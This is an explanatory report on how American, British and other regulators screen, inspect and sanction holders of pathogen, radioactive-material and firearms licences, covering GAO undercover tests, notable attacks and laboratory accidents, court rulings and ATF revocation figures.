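### What a refusal rate can tell us

The number of people a check turns away is a poor measure of how well it works. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a licence and 10 of them mean harm. If the check catches half of those 10 and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of everyone else, it turns away about 105 people, of whom only 5 mean harm.

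| | Mean harm | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| Licensed | 5 | 9,890 | 9,895 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

About 95 per cent of the people refused are harmless, because harmless applicants far outnumber dangerous ones. If officials became more cautious and refused 2 per cent of the harmless applicants, but still caught only half of the dangerous ones, refusals would almost double, to about 205. The authority would look twice as strict, but nobody would be safer because the same five dangerous people would still get their licences.

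A low refusal rate is just as hard to interpret. Some people do not apply because they expect to fail, and a laboratory is unlikely to put forward a candidate it knows has a conviction. The pathogen programme's 18 refusals could therefore come from a very good check or a poor one. To tell which, we would need to know how many dangerous people got through, and usually nobody finds that out until one of them does something dangerous.

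Undercover tests avoid this problem, because the testers know from the start that the application is false.

### Three rounds of undercover tests

GAO has tested the licensing of radioactive materials in this way three times, and published the results in 2007, 2016 and 2022.

For the 2007 test, investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. In February, one applied to the NRC and the other to an Agreement State, with nearly identical applications. GAO reported that an NRC examiner rang nine days after the investigators posted the form and asked for corrections, including a promise that the company would bring its machines back to its office before moving them to a new site. The investigators made the promise, although the company had no office. The licence arrived about four weeks after they had applied, and nobody from the NRC had visited.

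The state examiner said she would inspect the company's premises before granting a licence, as was long-standing policy in that state. The investigators withdrew the application. The NRC's guidance at the time listed a site visit as one of several checks that an examiner with no suspicions could skip.

The investigators then approached two suppliers with a version of the licence that overstated what the company could buy. Both agreed to sell, and together they offered enough to reach Category 3. One supplier said it did not check customers' licences with the NRC.

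The NRC suspended its licensing programme on June 1, 2007, the day GAO told it the results. Eleven days later it issued stricter guidance, which generally called for a site visit or a face-to-face meeting before any new licence, according to GAO.

In 2015, GAO ran a second test to check whether the visits worked. It created three companies and rented empty premises for them, but did not try to make the premises look like working businesses. It applied for licences from one NRC office and two Agreement States, and officials visited all three sites. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the NRC office and one of the states found the safety facilities inadequate and the applications incomplete, and neither issued a licence. In the other state, the reviewer handed over the licence at the end of the visit. The state later concluded that the reviewer had not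 followed all of its procedures.

As before, sellers were the weaker safeguard. GAO used this licence to get offers from two sellers that together added up to a Category 2 quantity, though it did not complete either purchase.

The state revoked the licence and warned the sellers. The NRC retrained staff and told the states to stop assuming that applicants were acting in good faith. In 2019 it tightened its guidance again, requiring visits to all unknown applicants and adding questions about security. GAO now considers its recommendation on site visits implemented.

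In the third test, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators bypassed the licensing offices and used shell companies with forged licences to order Category 3 quantities directly from sellers. Two American vendors accepted payment and shipped the material in November 2021 and March 2022. The investigators refused each package on arrival, so it stayed with the shipper or went back to the vendor. The NRC says GAO had set up five shell companies in four Agreement States.

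A foreign vendor stopped another purchase by contacting the state to check the licence. The state realised that the licence was false and called the FBI. No American rule required this check, and the vendor lost a sale by making it.

Each test involved only two or three attempts, too few to estimate how often a real impostor would succeed, but the tests do show where the system was weak. A regulator who visited usually noticed something was wrong, and the one visit that failed did so because the reviewer did not follow the procedures. But careful screening by the regulator achieves little if a seller will accept a forged document. The pathogen programme does not rely on sellers in this way, because the agency must approve every transfer.

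GAO wanted the NRC to immediately order sellers to confirm Category 3 licences with the regulator. NRC officials acknowledged that they had the power to do this but said there was not enough reason to use it. They preferred to write a new rule, which would have let sellers either phone the regulator or use the NRC's online verification system. The draft rule failed in the 2–2 vote of March 2024. The commissioners had also split 2–2 in 2009 over tracking Category 3 sources.

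As a result, a seller of a Category 3 source can still rely on a copy of the buyer's licence. GAO reported that by March 2026 the NRC had also put off plans to make licences harder to forge with features such as QR codes. The NRC intended to resume testing between July and September 2026 and finish by the end of March 2027.

The two agencies disagree mainly about which harms count. The NRC considers only deaths and injuries that radiation causes quickly, whereas GAO also includes the effects of evacuation and clean-up. GAO estimates that a dirty bomb made from a Category 3 source could lead to hundreds of deaths from evacuations and cost billions of dollars. In May 2019 an accident at the University of Washington released less than a Category 3 quantity of caesium, and the clean-up and other costs came to $156 million. GAO has the stronger argument, because a telephone call before each sale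 costs little compared with losses of that size. The foreign vendor made such a call without being told to.

### Three men who passed the checks

Unlike GAO's investigators, the people in the following cases intended, or probably intended, to hurt others. They had lawful access to weapons or pathogens, and each case exposed a different weakness in screening.

The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 held a standard firearms licence. He was an Australian who had moved to New Zealand in August 2017 and applied for the licence within weeks. The police interviewed him at home and spoke to two referees. One was meant to be a close relative, but the sister he put forward lived in Australia, and the police instead accepted a friend who knew him mainly from playing games online. The other referee was the friend's parent.

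New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry, which reported in 2020, found that the police had not properly considered whether the friend knew the applicant well enough to replace a relative as a referee. The police learned little from the most personal check in the process because the people they asked could say little about his daily life or opinions. Better referees might not have exposed him, because he had kept his plans to himself, and the commission concluded that the authorities could have detected those plans only by chance. But police ask a close relative in order to hear from someone who might have noticed a change, and in his case they didn't hear from anyone like that.

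On December 14, 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Police shot the older one, Sajid Akram, dead at the scene and charged his son Naveed with murder. Sajid had six registered guns and a New South Wales firearms licence, which police had issued in 2023. Australia's domestic intelligence agency had looked into Naveed's associates in 2019 and decided that Naveed posed no continuing threat.

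Licensing may have failed in two ways. The officials who granted Sajid's licence in 2023 may not have known about the earlier investigation of his son, or may not have thought it relevant. The licence also ran for five years, so they were not due to review him again until 2028. A federal royal commission is due to deliver its final report by December 2026, and until then it is too early to say how much either failure mattered.

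Ten days after the attack, the New South Wales parliament cut the length of licences from five years to two. It also limited most owners to four guns, with a higher limit for farmers and some sport shooters. In January 2026 the federal parliament passed a law that allows intelligence agencies to contribute to background checks for gun licences. The shorter licences and the intelligence checks depend on each other. Under a two-year term, Sajid's licence would have come up for renewal in 2025, but this would have helped only if the official handling it had learned something new. Frequent renewals without better information would mostly add paperwork, which is also the NRC's complaint about its ten-year recheck.

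Bruce Ivins is the best-known example of an approved insider. He was a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. The Department of Justice concluded in 2010 that he alone had posted the anthrax letters of 2001. He had killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

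The scientific part of that evidence is weaker than the department suggested. Investigators had concluded that the anthrax in the letters came from a flask in Ivins's laboratory. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the work and found that the genetic results were consistent with this origin, but that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The department also relied on other evidence, including Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory. His guilt is probable but not certain.

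Whether or not he posted the letters, the Army had missed warning signs about him. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists studied his medical records with a federal court's permission, and reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from working with anthrax. The panel also found that the Army could have discovered this by requesting records he had given it permission to see. The FBI's present check might not have caught him either, because it would find a conviction or a committal to a mental institution, and in 2001 he had neither.

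President Obama ordered tighter controls on the most dangerous pathogens in July 2010, and the Tier 1 suitability checks followed in 2012. These checks address the problem more directly than another search of records would, because they make the laboratory responsible for watching people it already trusts. They still depend on colleagues being willing to report a friend.

### How much discretion American courts allow

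A police officer who has doubts about an applicant with a clean record can act on those doubts only if the law allows discretion. In the United States, the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, limits that discretion for guns, but there is no similar right to possess anthrax or caesium.

The leading case is *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2022 by six votes to three. New York had required anyone who wanted to carry a concealed handgun for self-defence to show "proper cause", meaning a greater need than other people had. The court struck down this requirement, and its decision also ruled out similar rules in five other states, including California and New Jersey. It also set a new test for gun laws, under which a government defending one must show that it fits the country's historical tradition of regulating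 firearms.

In a footnote, the court's majority said its decision should not cast doubt on the shall-issue licensing systems that 43 states used for carrying guns, because these applied narrow, objective standards, such as passing a background check or completing a safety course. It added that long waits or very high fees could still make such a system unconstitutional.

*Bruen* therefore ended the power to refuse a carry permit because the applicant had no special need for one. It was less clear about refusals based on character. Within days, New York rewrote its law to require "good moral character", which it defined as the temperament and judgement to be trusted with a weapon. The new law also made applicants list their social media accounts. In October 2024 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, let the character requirement stand but blocked the social media rule. The judges left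 open whether an official could apply the character requirement unlawfully in a particular case. In April 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

Permit-to-purchase laws affect people who want a gun at home as well as people who want to carry one. Maryland requires most handgun buyers to get a licence first, which involves fingerprints, a background check and a four-hour course. The state has up to 30 days to decide. In November 2023 a Fourth Circuit panel found the law unconstitutional by 2 votes to 1, because the majority saw no historical precedent for making every buyer wait while the state checked whether they were dangerous. The full court reversed that decision in August 2024 by 14 votes to 2. It read the footnote in *Bruen* to mean that shall-issue licensing is presumptively lawful, and held that a short processing delay does not by itself violate the right to bear arms.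 The Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2025.

In August 2025, however, a panel of another appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, ruled two to one that New Mexico's seven-day waiting period for gun purchases was probably unconstitutional. The state made buyers wait the full week even if they had already passed their background check. Under these rulings, a state that needs several weeks to interview applicants and contact referees has a stronger legal case than one that simply makes buyers wait, provided that it licenses everyone who meets its published criteria.

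## Inspecting licence holders

Screening shows what an applicant is like only at the time of applying, so inspectors have to visit licence holders to find out whether they keep to the conditions. Inspectors visit American pathogen laboratories about every 14 months on average, while many gun dealers go five years or more without a visit. But frequent visits achieve little if inspectors look at the wrong things. An Army laboratory in Utah mistakenly sent out live anthrax for 12 years, and inspectors never caught it.

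### How often inspectors come

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. The CDC did 119 of these, APHIS did 24, and the two agencies did 53 jointly. The program had 230 registered organisations at the end of the year.

How often inspectors visit depends partly on risk. They review the whole operation before each renewal, normally every three years. Between renewals they make at least one "verification" visit to check selected areas, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). Inspections are annual for laboratories at biosafety level 4 (the highest level of containment, for organisms such as Ebola virus), all organisations for which APHIS is the lead agency, and the more complex ones under the CDC, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FSAP Inspection Overview*. The average inspection took three days in 2015, according to the Federal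 Select Agent Program. One or two people can inspect a simple laboratory in a day, whereas GAO found that the largest sites could take up to ten inspectors a couple of weeks.

For radioactive materials, the NRC's inspection manual has long set intervals of one, two, three or five years, depending on the type of licence. A firm that takes radiography sources from site to site to examine welds is due a visit every year, and a builder with a portable gauge for measuring soil density every five years. According to GAO, sites with past problems get more attention, while those with a good history get the minimum. In Agreement States, state inspectors make the visits. By contrast, the NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, where they visit the control room, read the logbooks and watch tests and repairs.

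Gun dealers see inspectors much less often. The ATF made about 8,700 compliance inspections in the 2023 fiscal year, with roughly 800 inspectors. There were about 130,000 federal firearms licences, of which some 50,000 belonged to collectors. At that rate, the other 80,000 licence holders would be inspected about once every nine years on average. The ATF concentrates on dealers it considers risky, but the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2013 that 58 per cent of licensees had gone more than five years without an inspection. In 2025 the department proposed to cut about two-thirds of the inspectors. If inspections fell in proportion, the average gap would exceed 25 years.

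Congress limits the ATF to one routine inspection of a dealer in any 12 months, but the agency has so few inspectors that the limit rarely matters. No federal agency inspects ordinary private gun owners. In Britain, the police may check an owner's guns and storage when the certificate comes up for renewal.

| Licence holder | Usual gap between visits | Notice | What inspectors mainly examine |
|---|---|---|---|
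| American pathogen laboratory | About 14 months on average | Sometimes | Records, vials, locks and alarms, rooms, staff interviews |
| American user of radioactive materials | One to five years | Usually none | Staff at work, radiation levels, security, records |
| American gun dealer | About nine years on average | Usually none | Logbook, guns in stock, buyers' forms |
| British gun owner | Five years | Usually an appointment | Guns held, storage |

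### Why records matter

Suppose an inspector visits a laboratory unannounced every 36 months, and the staff once leave an alarm switched off for 3 months. If the lapse is equally likely to start at any time, the chance that a visit falls during it is 3/36, or about 8 per cent. If the alarm keeps a log, and the lapse stays in the log for 12 months after it ends, the inspector can discover it during a 15-month period, and the chance rises to 15/36, or about 42 per cent.

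In general, suppose a lapse lasts *d* months and stays visible in the records for another *r* months, and inspectors visit every *T* months. The chance that they discover the lapse at a visit is then *(d + r)/T*, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies this formula to the same lapse with different gaps between visits.

| Gap between visits | Chance without records | Chance with 12 months of records |
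|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 100% |
| 3 years | 8% | 42% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% |
| 9 years | 3% | 14% |

Without the log, the regulator would have to visit about every seven months to have a 42 per cent chance of catching the lapse. Keeping a year of records therefore raises the chance here as much as making five times as many visits. This assumes that staff keep the log honestly and that the inspector reads it properly. If the staff falsify it, the chance falls back to 8 per cent.

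Gun dealers must keep their sales records for as long as they stay in business, so in principle an inspector can find an unlawful sale at the next visit. But with visits nine years apart, the inspector would find it four and a half years later on average, by which time the gun could be anywhere. Long-lasting records make up for infrequent visits in identifying careless dealers, but not in recovering a gun before someone uses it.

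### What inspectors find in pathogen laboratories

Inspectors nearly always find possible breaches of the rules. *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017), a study by the US health department's inspector general, counted 8,111 possible breaches in 500 CDC inspections between 2013 and 2015. All 275 organisations inspected had at least two. The median was 22, and one organisation had 161. Biosafety, which means preventing accidental infection or release, accounted for 31 per cent of the findings, and security for 29 per cent. Most of the biosafety findings were departures from two national guides to laboratory practice.

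These totals count trivial and dangerous breaches equally. In *Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections*, Bjork and Sosin (2017) instead scored each breach for severity. They analysed 2,267 findings from 296 CDC-led inspections in 2014 and 2015, split almost equally between biosafety and security. The most common biosafety problems involved equipment and facilities (28 per cent), and the most common security problems involved restrictions on access (33 per cent). The more serious biosafety findings tended to involve containment, while the more serious security findings tended to involve inventory discrepancies.

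Commercial laboratories had the highest median risk score per inspection, at 17, compared with 10 for university and federal laboratories and 8 for state and local government laboratories. Laboratories at the highest containment level scored worse than others on biosafety, with a median of 13 against 5, but better on security, with 0 against 4. Their higher biosafety score may partly reflect how much can go wrong in such a laboratory, so it does not show that their staff are more careless.

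Inspectors have long been criticised for how they spend their time. Experts and laboratory staff told GAO that inspectors spent too long counting vials, since a count cannot detect the theft of a trace amount of a pathogen. Some staff also complained about the time spent matching nicknames such as "Rob" with registered names such as "Robert". Inspectors in Britain and Canada do not count vials on every visit. But an incorrect count can still reveal a badly run laboratory, and checking a sample of vials might reveal this as well as a full count would.

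Inspectors now report their findings faster. The CDC took up to 224 business days to issue a report in 2016, and 27 per cent of its reports missed the 30-day target, according to GAO. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 197 final reports. All met the target, taking 16 business days on average. Inspectors also found ten problems, at four organisations, that needed urgent action. They tell the laboratory about such problems immediately, so a slow final report mainly delays the correction of less serious ones.

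### Surprise visits

If inspectors give notice, the holder can correct lapses before they arrive. In the alarm example, the staff would switch the alarm back on, and the inspector could discover the lapse only from the log. The chance of discovery would fall from 15/36 (about 42 per cent) to 12/36 (about 33 per cent). Surprise inspections therefore add little where good records exist, and matter most for lapses that leave no trace, such as staff working without protective equipment.

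Serious findings have made up a larger share of the results of the CDC's unannounced inspections than of its announced ones, but surprise may not be the reason. Bjork and Sosin found that 21 per cent of biosafety findings from unannounced inspections were in the upper risk levels, compared with 12 per cent from announced ones. For security, the figures were 18 and 7 per cent. They suggested that more unannounced visits might help. However, the CDC made some unannounced visits in response to complaints or known problems, which would raise the share of serious findings even if surprise made no difference. A full renewal inspection could also turn up more minor breaches, which would make the serious ones a smaller share.

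Inspectors have practical reasons to give notice, since the people who can answer questions need to be there and new applicants have no existing work to hide. HHS OIG reported that the CDC aimed to make about 30 per cent of its inspections unannounced. It fell short in 2013 and 2014, when it concentrated on announced visits to train inspectors, and exceeded the goal in 2015. In February 2017 the programme decided to make every verification visit unannounced.

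The pandemic interrupted inspections, which fell from 77 per cent of the number of registered organisations in 2019 to 61 per cent in 2020, before recovering to between 85 and 88 per cent in the next three years, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*. The programme now also does some inspections remotely, always with notice, and combines remote and on-site work in others. Reading documents from an office saves travel and leaves more time on site for watching people work. However, a wholly remote inspection is a poor substitute for a verification visit, because inspectors cannot arrive unannounced or observe the work directly.

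### The live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that should have been dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that supplied killed spores to other laboratories for research and for testing detection equipment. Over 12 years, Dugway had sent live spores to nearly 200 laboratories around the world, according to GAO, but nobody became ill.

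Dugway used gamma radiation to kill the spores, then tried to grow bacteria from a small part of each batch to check that none had survived. Neither step was reliable. When the Pentagon had the batches in Dugway's stock retested, about half contained live spores.

Inspectors had little chance of noticing that anthrax recorded as dead was still alive, because the rules covered only live organisms. Once Dugway had recorded a batch as dead, nobody had to account for it as a select agent or ask the CDC to approve its transfer. An inspector could have counted every vial recorded as live and found the inventory correct.

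Inspectors did not have to check whether the killing method worked either. The programme told GAO that laboratories were responsible for validating their procedures. Some of the experts GAO consulted thought this lack of attention might have contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015. Inspectors had concentrated on security, partly because the programme began as a response to terrorism. APHIS officials gave another reason, which was that an inspector can more easily see whether a door has a lock than judge whether scientists are carrying out a procedure safely.

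Even if inspectors had examined the method, they would have lacked a clear standard to judge it by. GAO's earlier report, also called *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), found that there was little federal guidance on how to prove that a method kills an organism, so laboratories varied in how rigorously they tested their methods.

The military had its own inspectors. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that department rules did not require these inspectors to consider weaknesses already identified at a site, according to Pandora Report's *DoD Biosafety Failures* (2016), a summary on a biodefence website. The inspector general thought that considering those weaknesses could help with recurring problems.

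New select-agent rules in January 2017 required laboratories to validate their methods for killing organisms. These methods are now easier to inspect because there should be test results to check, but inspectors need to know enough to tell good results from bad ones.

### General inspectors and specialists

The pathogen programme's inspectors are highly qualified. Many at the CDC have doctorates in microbiology or related fields, and many at APHIS are vets. Most of the laboratory staff GAO interviewed thought their inspectors knew enough to do the job. But inspectors also check alarms, ventilation and computer records, and no one is an expert in all of them. At one point APHIS was so short of staff that it had a security specialist inspecting the ventilation systems that keep organisms from escaping. It hired a facilities specialist in August 2017.

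Specialist inspectors are expensive. In 2017 the CDC had 51 inspector posts, seven of them vacant, and APHIS had 11. Together they had about one post for every four or five laboratories, while the ATF had about one inspector for every 100 firearms businesses. The laboratory inspectors still struggled to keep up. They also processed changes to registrations, and APHIS inspectors generally spent 50 to 75 per cent of their time travelling. The CDC inspected 144 organisations in 2015, down from 161 in 2014, and attributed the fall to a shortage of inspectors.

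General inspectors can cover more sites and are easier to replace. They are good enough for checks with a clear right answer, such as whether every gun in a dealer's logbook is on the shelf or has a sales form, but would be much less useful for judging whether a dose of radiation had sterilised a flask of spores. A regulator can partly make up for this by drawing on experts outside its own staff. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which inspects laboratories, can put scientific questions to outside expert committees. The Dutch authorities accredit biosafety officers inside laboratories that work with genetically modified organisms, so that a qualified person is present every day.

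Knowledgeable inspectors can also overreach. Several laboratories told GAO that inspectors had insisted on their own idea of best practice, which neither the regulations nor the inspection checklists required. Holding inspectors to a checklist limits this, but it also makes them less likely to pursue dangers that are not on it.

### Regulators that run laboratories

The CDC and APHIS also run laboratories that need permission from their own programme. Many of the 18 experts GAO brought together doubted that an agency could be fully independent when overseeing its own laboratories. Officials replied that the arrangement gives inspectors access to scientists who can explain unfamiliar techniques and helps the programme respond quickly to accidents.

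The agencies separated the two roles in stages. In 2003 the CDC moved its inspectors to an office that had no registered laboratories. In 2012 the agencies agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC laboratories, and in March 2015 they agreed that the CDC would lead inspections of laboratories owned by the Department of Agriculture, of which APHIS is part. APHIS still led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories later that year. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change.

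Even when APHIS led inspections of CDC laboratories, it relied on CDC inspectors to take part, because they knew more about human diseases. To be fully independent, APHIS would have had to hire its own specialists in those diseases, duplicating the CDC's expertise.

There is some evidence of uneven treatment. GAO's 2016 report found that the programme referred several laboratories for further investigation after they failed to kill organisms completely, but did not refer two similar incidents at the health department in 2014. GAO described the referrals as inconsistent in general, so this does not prove favouritism, but an independent regulator would have been less open to that suspicion.

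Britain avoids this conflict of interest because the Health and Safety Executive is not part of the same agency as any laboratory it inspects. Swiss officials told GAO that they had permanently handed inspections of one laboratory to another jurisdiction because the laboratory was in the same hierarchy as the regulator. That is an easy solution when only a few laboratories are affected.

Publishing inspection reports would let outsiders check for favouritism. The NRC publishes the locations of nuclear facilities and many of its inspection reports. Because of security concerns, the pathogen programme does not disclose its laboratories' locations or the details of their breaches. Security is a strong reason to hide the addresses of anthrax stocks, but a weaker reason to withhold lessons from accidents, which the programme could share without naming the laboratory.

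### Self-inspection and outside auditors

Registered laboratories must inspect themselves every year. In a 2018 study of 21 organisations, 18 told HHS OIG that they had done so for every area where they used or stored select agents. Most reported finding biosafety problems, as did the CDC's own inspectors. Self-inspectors know the site and can check it more often than officials can, but the laboratory decides what to record. Nearly three-quarters of organisations reported no theft, loss or release to the CDC between 2013 and 2015, and CDC officials worried that some of them were a greater risk than those that reported incidents.

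Penalties can make this worse if people expect to be punished for reporting a mistake. Canada tries to prevent this by barring prosecutors from using certain accident reports in criminal proceedings against the people who made them, unless the reports were false or misleading. The American programme's confidential reporting lines do not solve the problem, because they have received no more than five reports a year since 2015.

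Outside auditors would be more detached than a laboratory's own staff, and a White House report in January 2017 suggested adding accreditation by outside groups to federal inspection. But an auditor whom the laboratory chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For one group of factories, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks on their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The changes did not require more inspections. Pollution is easier to measure than laboratory safety, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere.

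## Suspending and revoking a licence

Inspectors find breaches at nearly every pathogen laboratory and at many gun dealers. Revoking a licence for every breach would close almost all the laboratories and many of the gun shops. Regulators respond to most breaches with a letter and a deadline. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates pathogen laboratories in the United States, reported that it suspended or revoked no registrations in 2024. Gun dealers lose their licences more often, but still rarely. Regulators are much more willing to stop a holder's work for a few months than to end it permanently.

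### The range of sanctions

The table lists the main sanctions from the mildest to the most severe.

| Sanction | What it means for the holder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan | Fix the problems by agreed dates and keep working | A pathogen laboratory that sends in progress reports |
| Fine | Pay and keep the licence | Texas A&M University's $1 million in 2008 |
| Restriction | Stop one activity or close one room | A laboratory whose ventilation has failed |
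| Suspension | Stop all licensed work for a time | The Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in 2019 |
| Revocation | Lose the licence | A gun shop that knowingly skips background checks |
| Refusal to renew | Lose the licence when its term ends | A dealer with a disqualifying conviction |
| Prosecution | Face a criminal fine or prison | Knowingly sending anthrax to an unregistered laboratory |

Some regulators have few options between a warning and revocation. The Gun Control Act lets the ATF fine a dealer or suspend a licence only for a few kinds of breach, such as selling to a barred buyer without a background check. For most other breaches, the ATF can report the violations, send a warning letter, call the dealer to a "warning conference" or start to revoke the licence. British police can revoke a gun certificate but have no formal power to suspend it.

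Instead of revoking a dealer's licence, the ATF sometimes agrees to a settlement in which the dealer keeps it in return for extra inspections, an outside audit or a temporary closure. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Risk-Based Inspection* (2023) reviewed 30 of these settlements and found that the ATF had no system for tracking them. Sixteen dealers had waived the legal limit of one inspection a year, but the ATF did not inspect five of them at all during the waiver. Another dealer signed a two-year settlement in April 2020. The ATF began its first follow-up inspection in January 2022 and found about 150 guns missing.

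### Matching the sanction to the breach

The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates pathogens, publishes its scale for grading breaches in *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. Copying errors in an inventory are a low-level breach, and failing to carry out the yearly self-inspection is a moderate one. A breach is serious if it poses an immediate threat or shows that the laboratory needs to change how it works, for instance because its inventory is so inaccurate that nobody could tell whether something was missing. Repeating a minor breach can make it count as more serious.

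A laboratory with several serious or repeated breaches has 30 days to fix them, or it can agree a corrective plan with a longer timetable. The plan is voluntary, but a laboratory that declines one and misses the deadline risks suspension or revocation. Plans can run for years. One of the two in force during 2024 had started in 2020.

If the danger is more urgent, the programme can order an "immediate action", which stops work by one scientist, in one room or with one organism. It suspends the whole laboratory when a breach presents an imminent danger, and refers every suspended laboratory for further investigation. It revokes a licence only when a laboratory threatens safety and is unwilling or unable to follow the rules, or when it cannot store its material securely. The table shows how the response changes as the same kind of breach gets worse.

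| Breach | Less severe version | More severe version |
|---|---|---|
| Working in an unregistered room | One lead scientist does it: immediate action | Several do it: suspension |
| Sending agents without approval | Several shipments: suspension | Repeated shipments to an unregistered recipient: revocation |
| Security so poor that a theft is imminent | Continuing the work adds to the danger: suspension | Even storage is unsafe: revocation |

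Officials still have to judge whether a danger is "imminent", so the scale leaves them considerable discretion. But a laboratory that thinks it has been treated too harshly can cite the scale. Outsiders who suspect the programme of leniency can't easily do so, because the details of most breaches are secret.

### Proof and appeals

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an American federal agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it withdraws the licence. The Act makes exceptions for willful breaches and for cases where public health or safety requires faster action.

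To revoke a gun dealer's licence, the ATF must show that the dealer broke the law willfully, but it does not have to prove that the dealer set out to break the law. An ATF lawyer told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that it is enough if the dealer knew the rules and either disregarded them or was plainly indifferent to them. The auditors found, however, that ATF staff disagreed about the standard.

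ATF's *Revocation of Firearms Licenses* sets out the procedure. The dealer has 15 days after the first notice to ask for a hearing, which takes place before the head of inspections in the local ATF division. If that official confirms the revocation, the dealer has 60 days to go to a federal court, which considers the case afresh. The dealer cannot trade during the court case without permission from ATF or the court.

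The NRC can act faster when safety requires it or the breach was willful, by issuing an order that takes effect immediately and holding any hearing afterwards. The holder can ask to delay the order by arguing that it rests on suspicion or error instead of adequate evidence. At the hearing, the NRC's staff have to prove their case.

In Britain, the police can revoke a shotgun certificate if they are satisfied that the holder is a danger to public safety or the peace. They can revoke a firearm certificate on similar grounds, or because the holder is unfit to be entrusted with a gun. The holder can appeal to the Crown Court in England and Wales, or to a sheriff in Scotland. The court makes its own decision on the merits, so it can uphold the revocation only if it finds grounds for it.

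| Holder | Who hears the appeal | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| American gun dealer | An ATF official, then a federal court | Can trade until the final notice, but then needs permission |
| User of radioactive materials | An NRC licensing board | Must obey an immediately effective order |
| American pathogen laboratory | The department that made the decision | Must stop work and keep the material secure |
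| British gun owner | The Crown Court or a sheriff | Police can demand the guns and keep them |

Under the British and NRC rules, the holder bears the burden of delay. This seems right for dangerous items, since a court can return a gun to an owner who wins an appeal but cannot undo a shooting. However, a business that has to close for months may fail before its appeal is decided, so holders need a quick hearing.

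### Two laboratories that had to stop

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to the bacteria. The law required the university to tell the CDC immediately, but it did not until April 2007, after a campaigner had asked for its records. The CDC first stopped the university's *Brucella* work. It then learned that the university had also failed to report that three other workers had shown signs of exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. On June 30, 2007, the CDC suspended all of the university's work with select agents.

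Inspectors visited the university that summer and found more breaches, including unapproved experiments and missing vials. In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty under the select-agent rules. It kept its registration and later resumed the research.

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, is the military's main laboratory for work on pathogens such as Ebola virus. In May 2018 a flood damaged the steam plant that sterilised its wastewater, and the institute switched to a chemical system. CDC inspectors who visited in June 2019 found problems with the new system and with how staff followed safety procedures. In July the CDC ordered the institute to stop its select-agent work. The Army said that no one had been infected and that the public had not been in danger.

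The CDC let the institute restart some work in November 2019 and cleared it for full operations in late March 2020. Restarting in stages lets inspectors watch the new procedures in use before the riskiest work resumes.

The Fort Detrick suspension followed an inspection, so it is the better example of a regulator catching a problem early. At Texas A&M, the CDC acted forcefully, but only after someone outside the programme had revealed an infection that had occurred more than a year earlier.

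### The ATF's zero-tolerance policy

Before 2021 the ATF rarely revoked a licence even for serious breaches. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General counted 23,124 dealers whose inspections between October 2010 and February 2022 found a breach that could justify revocation. The ATF recommended revocation for 529 of them, or 2.3 per cent. For 214 dealers, two or more inspections found sales to barred buyers, and the ATF recommended revocation for 15 of these dealers.

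The sanctions were also inconsistent. The auditors compared three dealers that had failed to run background checks. One that had failed four times received a warning letter, one that had failed nine times had to attend a warning conference, and one that had failed once faced revocation. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, reported that superiors often reduced investigators' recommendations of revocation to warnings.

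In June 2021 the Biden administration announced a "zero-tolerance" policy, under which the ATF would normally revoke the licence of any dealer who willfully sold to a barred buyer, skipped a background check, falsified records, ignored a request to trace a gun or refused an inspection. From March 2023, the ATF (2023) also published the results of inspections that had found these breaches.

The table's 2022 figure comes from the ATF, and the figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the agency's *Fact Sheet* series. The 2021 figure is an estimate based on the 0.4 per cent rate given by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Most of the figures count recommendations, which a hearing or a court may later overturn.

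| Fiscal year (October to September) | Inspections | Revocations | Share of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6,660 | About 27 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 6,979 | 90 | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 8,689 | 170 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 9,696 | 195 | 2.0% |
| 2025 | 8,472 | 83 | 1.0% |

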